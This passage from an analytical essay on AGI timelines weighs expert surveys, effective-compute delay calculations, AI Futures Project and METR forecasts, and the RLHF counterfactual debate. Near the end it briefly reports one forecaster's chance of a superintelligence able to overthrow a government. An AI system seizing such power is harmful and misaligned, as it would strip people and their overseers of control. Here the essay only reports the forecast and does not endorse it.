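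AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* addressed our question more directly. It went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and repeated nearly all the questions from a 2016 survey. In one group of questions, respondents imagined that the past decade had had only half as much of some input, such as research effort, funding or the fall in the price of computing, and estimated how much less progress there would have been.

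An answer to such a question can be converted into an estimate of delay. Suppose a respondent thinks that halving research effort would have reduced progress by 30%. Ten years of progress would then have taken 10 / 0.7, or 14.3 years. If the same relationship holds for small changes, losing 1% of researchers to narrow work would add about 19 days to a decade of progress.

But the question treats all research effort alike. Halving it would remove the same share of the insurer's engineers as of the transformer's inventors, and the dispute is about whether those two groups matter equally. Respondents also have to imagine a history that nobody has seen, and researchers have an obvious incentive to believe that research effort matters.

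In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than computing power as an important factor in a project's success, and more would spend extra money on talent first. That supports the earlier guess that narrow projects compete with frontier research more for engineers than for chips. But most AI researchers don't work at a frontier developer, and those who train small models may never run short of chips as Anthropic does.

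The most recent of these surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses by far the strictest definition. It defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

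The dates sound earlier than they are because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, counting AGI as having arrived if most panellists would agree that it existed. If both medians are taken at face value, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, where 0.5 is the chance by 2050 under that assumption.

The definition, by contrast, pushes the dates later. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was a mediocre interpreter or adviser to sommeliers would not meet it. A panellist might therefore give a late date because of a few occupations where progress is slow, and specialised work on those could matter a lot for meeting this definition. We can't tell from the median whether panellists were thinking of that or expected slower progress everywhere. They answered in April and May 2026, before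 several of the results that have since changed other forecasters' minds.

### The delay calculation

Many timeline models combine computing power and better methods into a single quantity, effective compute. A threefold compute multiplier, for example, triples a developer's effective compute without any new chips. When physical compute grows c times a year, algorithms improve a times a year, and AGI needs N times today's effective compute, the wait in years is

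t = log N / log(c × a).

Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute. If compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches that level in about 3.7 years. If compute only doubles each year, it takes about 5.1 years, or 1.4 years longer.

The figure of 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the right number. If it were a million, both waits and the delay would be 50% longer. If AGI needs an idea that no amount of present-day training would provide, no number is right, and most of the AAAI respondents seem to believe something like that.

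The figure for algorithms is also shaky. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range runs from 5.3 times a year down to 1.8, and it makes a large difference:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Wait if compute grows 4 times a year | Wait if it grows 2 times | Delay |
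|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 4.7 years | 7.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 years | 5.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.0 years | 3.9 years | 0.9 years |

Every row probably understates the delay, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If slower compute growth also cut the improvement in algorithms from 3 times a year to 2 times a year, the wait would be 6.6 years and the delay would be 2.9 years.

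### Where the claims sorter enters

The formula has no term for fine-tuned models. An ordinary application can move the date only by changing how much compute frontier developers have, either because its fees pay for chips or because it uses chips that they wanted. (It could also take a researcher away from work on algorithms, but the insurer's three engineers were never going to do that work.)

A single increase in compute, by a fraction x, brings AGI forward by

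log(1 + x) / log(c × a)

years. Our insurer's fees for a closed model leave Anthropic about $1,800 a year for R&D and other costs, compared with compute spending of about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so x is about 0.000000045. With effective compute growing 12 times a year, the insurer brings AGI forward by a little over half a second. Even that assumes the insurer's payments grow as fast as Anthropic's budget and that Anthropic is the company that gets there first.

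The same formula shows roughly how much all AI applications together delay AGI by using chips that could go to research. By the earlier estimate, switching every AI chip in the world to the five largest developers' R&D would multiply their R&D compute by three to five. If effective compute rose in the same proportion, AGI would arrive 5 to 8 months sooner. The gain could be larger, because more experiments would also improve algorithms faster.

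But if frontier developers had no commercial revenue and could only double their compute each year instead of quadrupling it, AGI would come about 17 months later by the first calculation. On these numbers, the money from applications affects the timing more than the chips they use. However, the doubling is a made-up figure, and investors might have funded faster growth, at least for a few years.

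Epoch AI has built this feedback into an economic model called GATE, in which automation raises output, some of that output goes into more chips, and more effective compute lets machines do a larger share of tasks. In this model, a claims sorter adds a little output but doesn't make the underlying AI any better at learning.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The most detailed forecasts that anyone updates regularly come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Its model runs through a series of milestones:

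- An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the same thing for research. The company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

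Only the last is AGI, and it is a much higher bar than matching ordinary skilled adults.

The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Horizons were doubling faster than he had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. This second change is a personal judgement, and it cuts the requirement by more than one and a half doublings.

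*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two other methods the group had added by August. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift for the automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

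The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. By the group's reading, METR's trial found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thinks its figures are too low. If the true value were 1.2, the automated coder would arrive about a year later, in spring 2029.

The third method uses the leading developer's revenue, which has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have once it had an automated coder, then estimate when the leading developer will reach that amount. If that amount were ten times today's revenue and revenue grew sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months.

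This method uses revenue as an indicator of AI ability, not as a cause of it. If ten thousand insurers started paying for Claude next month because a consultant had shown them how, revenue would rise and the forecast date would move closer, even though Claude was no better. Lifland and colleagues accept that revenue also depends on things like profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers. The growth of narrow applications can therefore make a revenue-based forecast too early, whatever effect that growth has on when AGI actually arrives.

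Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. His colleagues' median estimates were later, and they were much less sure of them.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
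| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The November revision

Three months later, the group had to revise its forecasts sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an investigation by outside researchers inside the company. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of this speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

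Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that progress is currently 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the delay calculation, growth in compute accounts for more than half of the yearly growth in effective compute. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, algorithms have to improve about 17-fold a year instead of threefold for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast. At that speed, the 3.7-year wait shrinks to 2.2 years. Any fee from an insurer would have a far smaller effect.

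The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slow down on purpose. Its members put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
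| Extend employees' own estimates of their productivity | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration today | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely on the same few facts about one company. The August methods also agreed with each other, yet the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration METR later estimated. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish what had gone wrong. The model may have underestimated the pace of progress, in which case the new dates are right. METR's estimate could also be too high, or the last year could have been unusual.

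Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The models involved were unreleased, which may be why the public index still looked steady. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the polls were informal, and programmers have badly misjudged their own speed before.

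Separate evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up since about 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause was the arrival of reasoning models. Frontier developers built these models with a new general method, and applications at most helped to pay for it.

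### Putting a date on one line of research

People have occasionally tried to estimate how much a particular piece of work changed the timing of AGI. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's rankings of answers. Ouyang and colleagues used it with GPT-3, and ChatGPT grew out of that work. Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI alignment team that developed RLHF, meant it to make AI safer. If it also brought AGI forward by a year, many of his colleagues would consider developing it a mistake.

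In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that the acceleration from RLHF was small. He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well at the time, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He added that holding it back might have led people to underestimate what models could do and made later progress more sudden. Critics replied that the damage came instead through ChatGPT, which they said set off a race among companies and brought in a great deal of money.

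Both sides could be right about the part they discuss, and the delay calculation shows how much their disagreement matters for the timing of AGI. If the investment boom would have started six months later without RLHF, and compute grows fourfold a year, developers today would have half as much compute and AGI would arrive 3.3 months later. If a rival's chatbot would have set off the same boom after only one month, the delay would be about 17 days. The length of the delay therefore depends almost entirely on how soon somebody else would have released a popular chatbot, which can't be determined from paper counts or benchmark scores.

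Chollet's claim that OpenAI set AGI back by 5 to 10 years looks extraordinary when measured in effective compute. A five-year delay would mean that the world would now have about 250,000 times as much effective compute without OpenAI's influence. Chollet would presumably reject this calculation, because effective compute measures progress only along the path the field took.

### Why the forecasters disagree

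Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance, without any slowdown, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

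In a conversation recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though full automation is a later milestone than AGI if it includes physical work.

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions of AGI. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which tracks how named forecasters change their minds, compares them on when AI will do "most purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people, though it acknowledges that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. "Most" cognitive labour is a much easier standard to meet than the "every occupation" used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and a model with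 very uneven abilities might meet the first many years before the second.

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement about timing, because people also draw different conclusions from the same facts. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI reached certain hypothetical levels of ability at research. The survey used hypothetical levels because people still disagreed significantly about what measurements of that ability imply. Eighteen people can't represent a field, but the format is good for separating disputes about today's AI from disputes about its consequences.

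The largest disagreement is about whether progress in one field carries over to others. The AI Futures Project expects developers to concentrate on programming and AI research, where they can easily grade the results, and expects the resulting AI researcher to solve the remaining problems within months. On that path, models could stay mediocre at insurance until late, and specialised work on coding would affect the timing of AGI far more than specialised work on insurance. Patel's earlier objection applies here, since the automated researcher would have to discover how to learn on the job before it could do most jobs.

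A forecaster who thinks that each kind of work needs its own data and practice will give later dates. Mechanize, which sells training environments, operates on the assumption that practice at particular tasks is worth paying for. If the forecaster is right, the records of thousands of insurers, hospitals and law firms could contribute to reaching AGI, provided that frontier developers can train on them. The insurer's labelled claims would then do more to bring AGI closer than its fees, but it doesn't currently share those claims with anyone.
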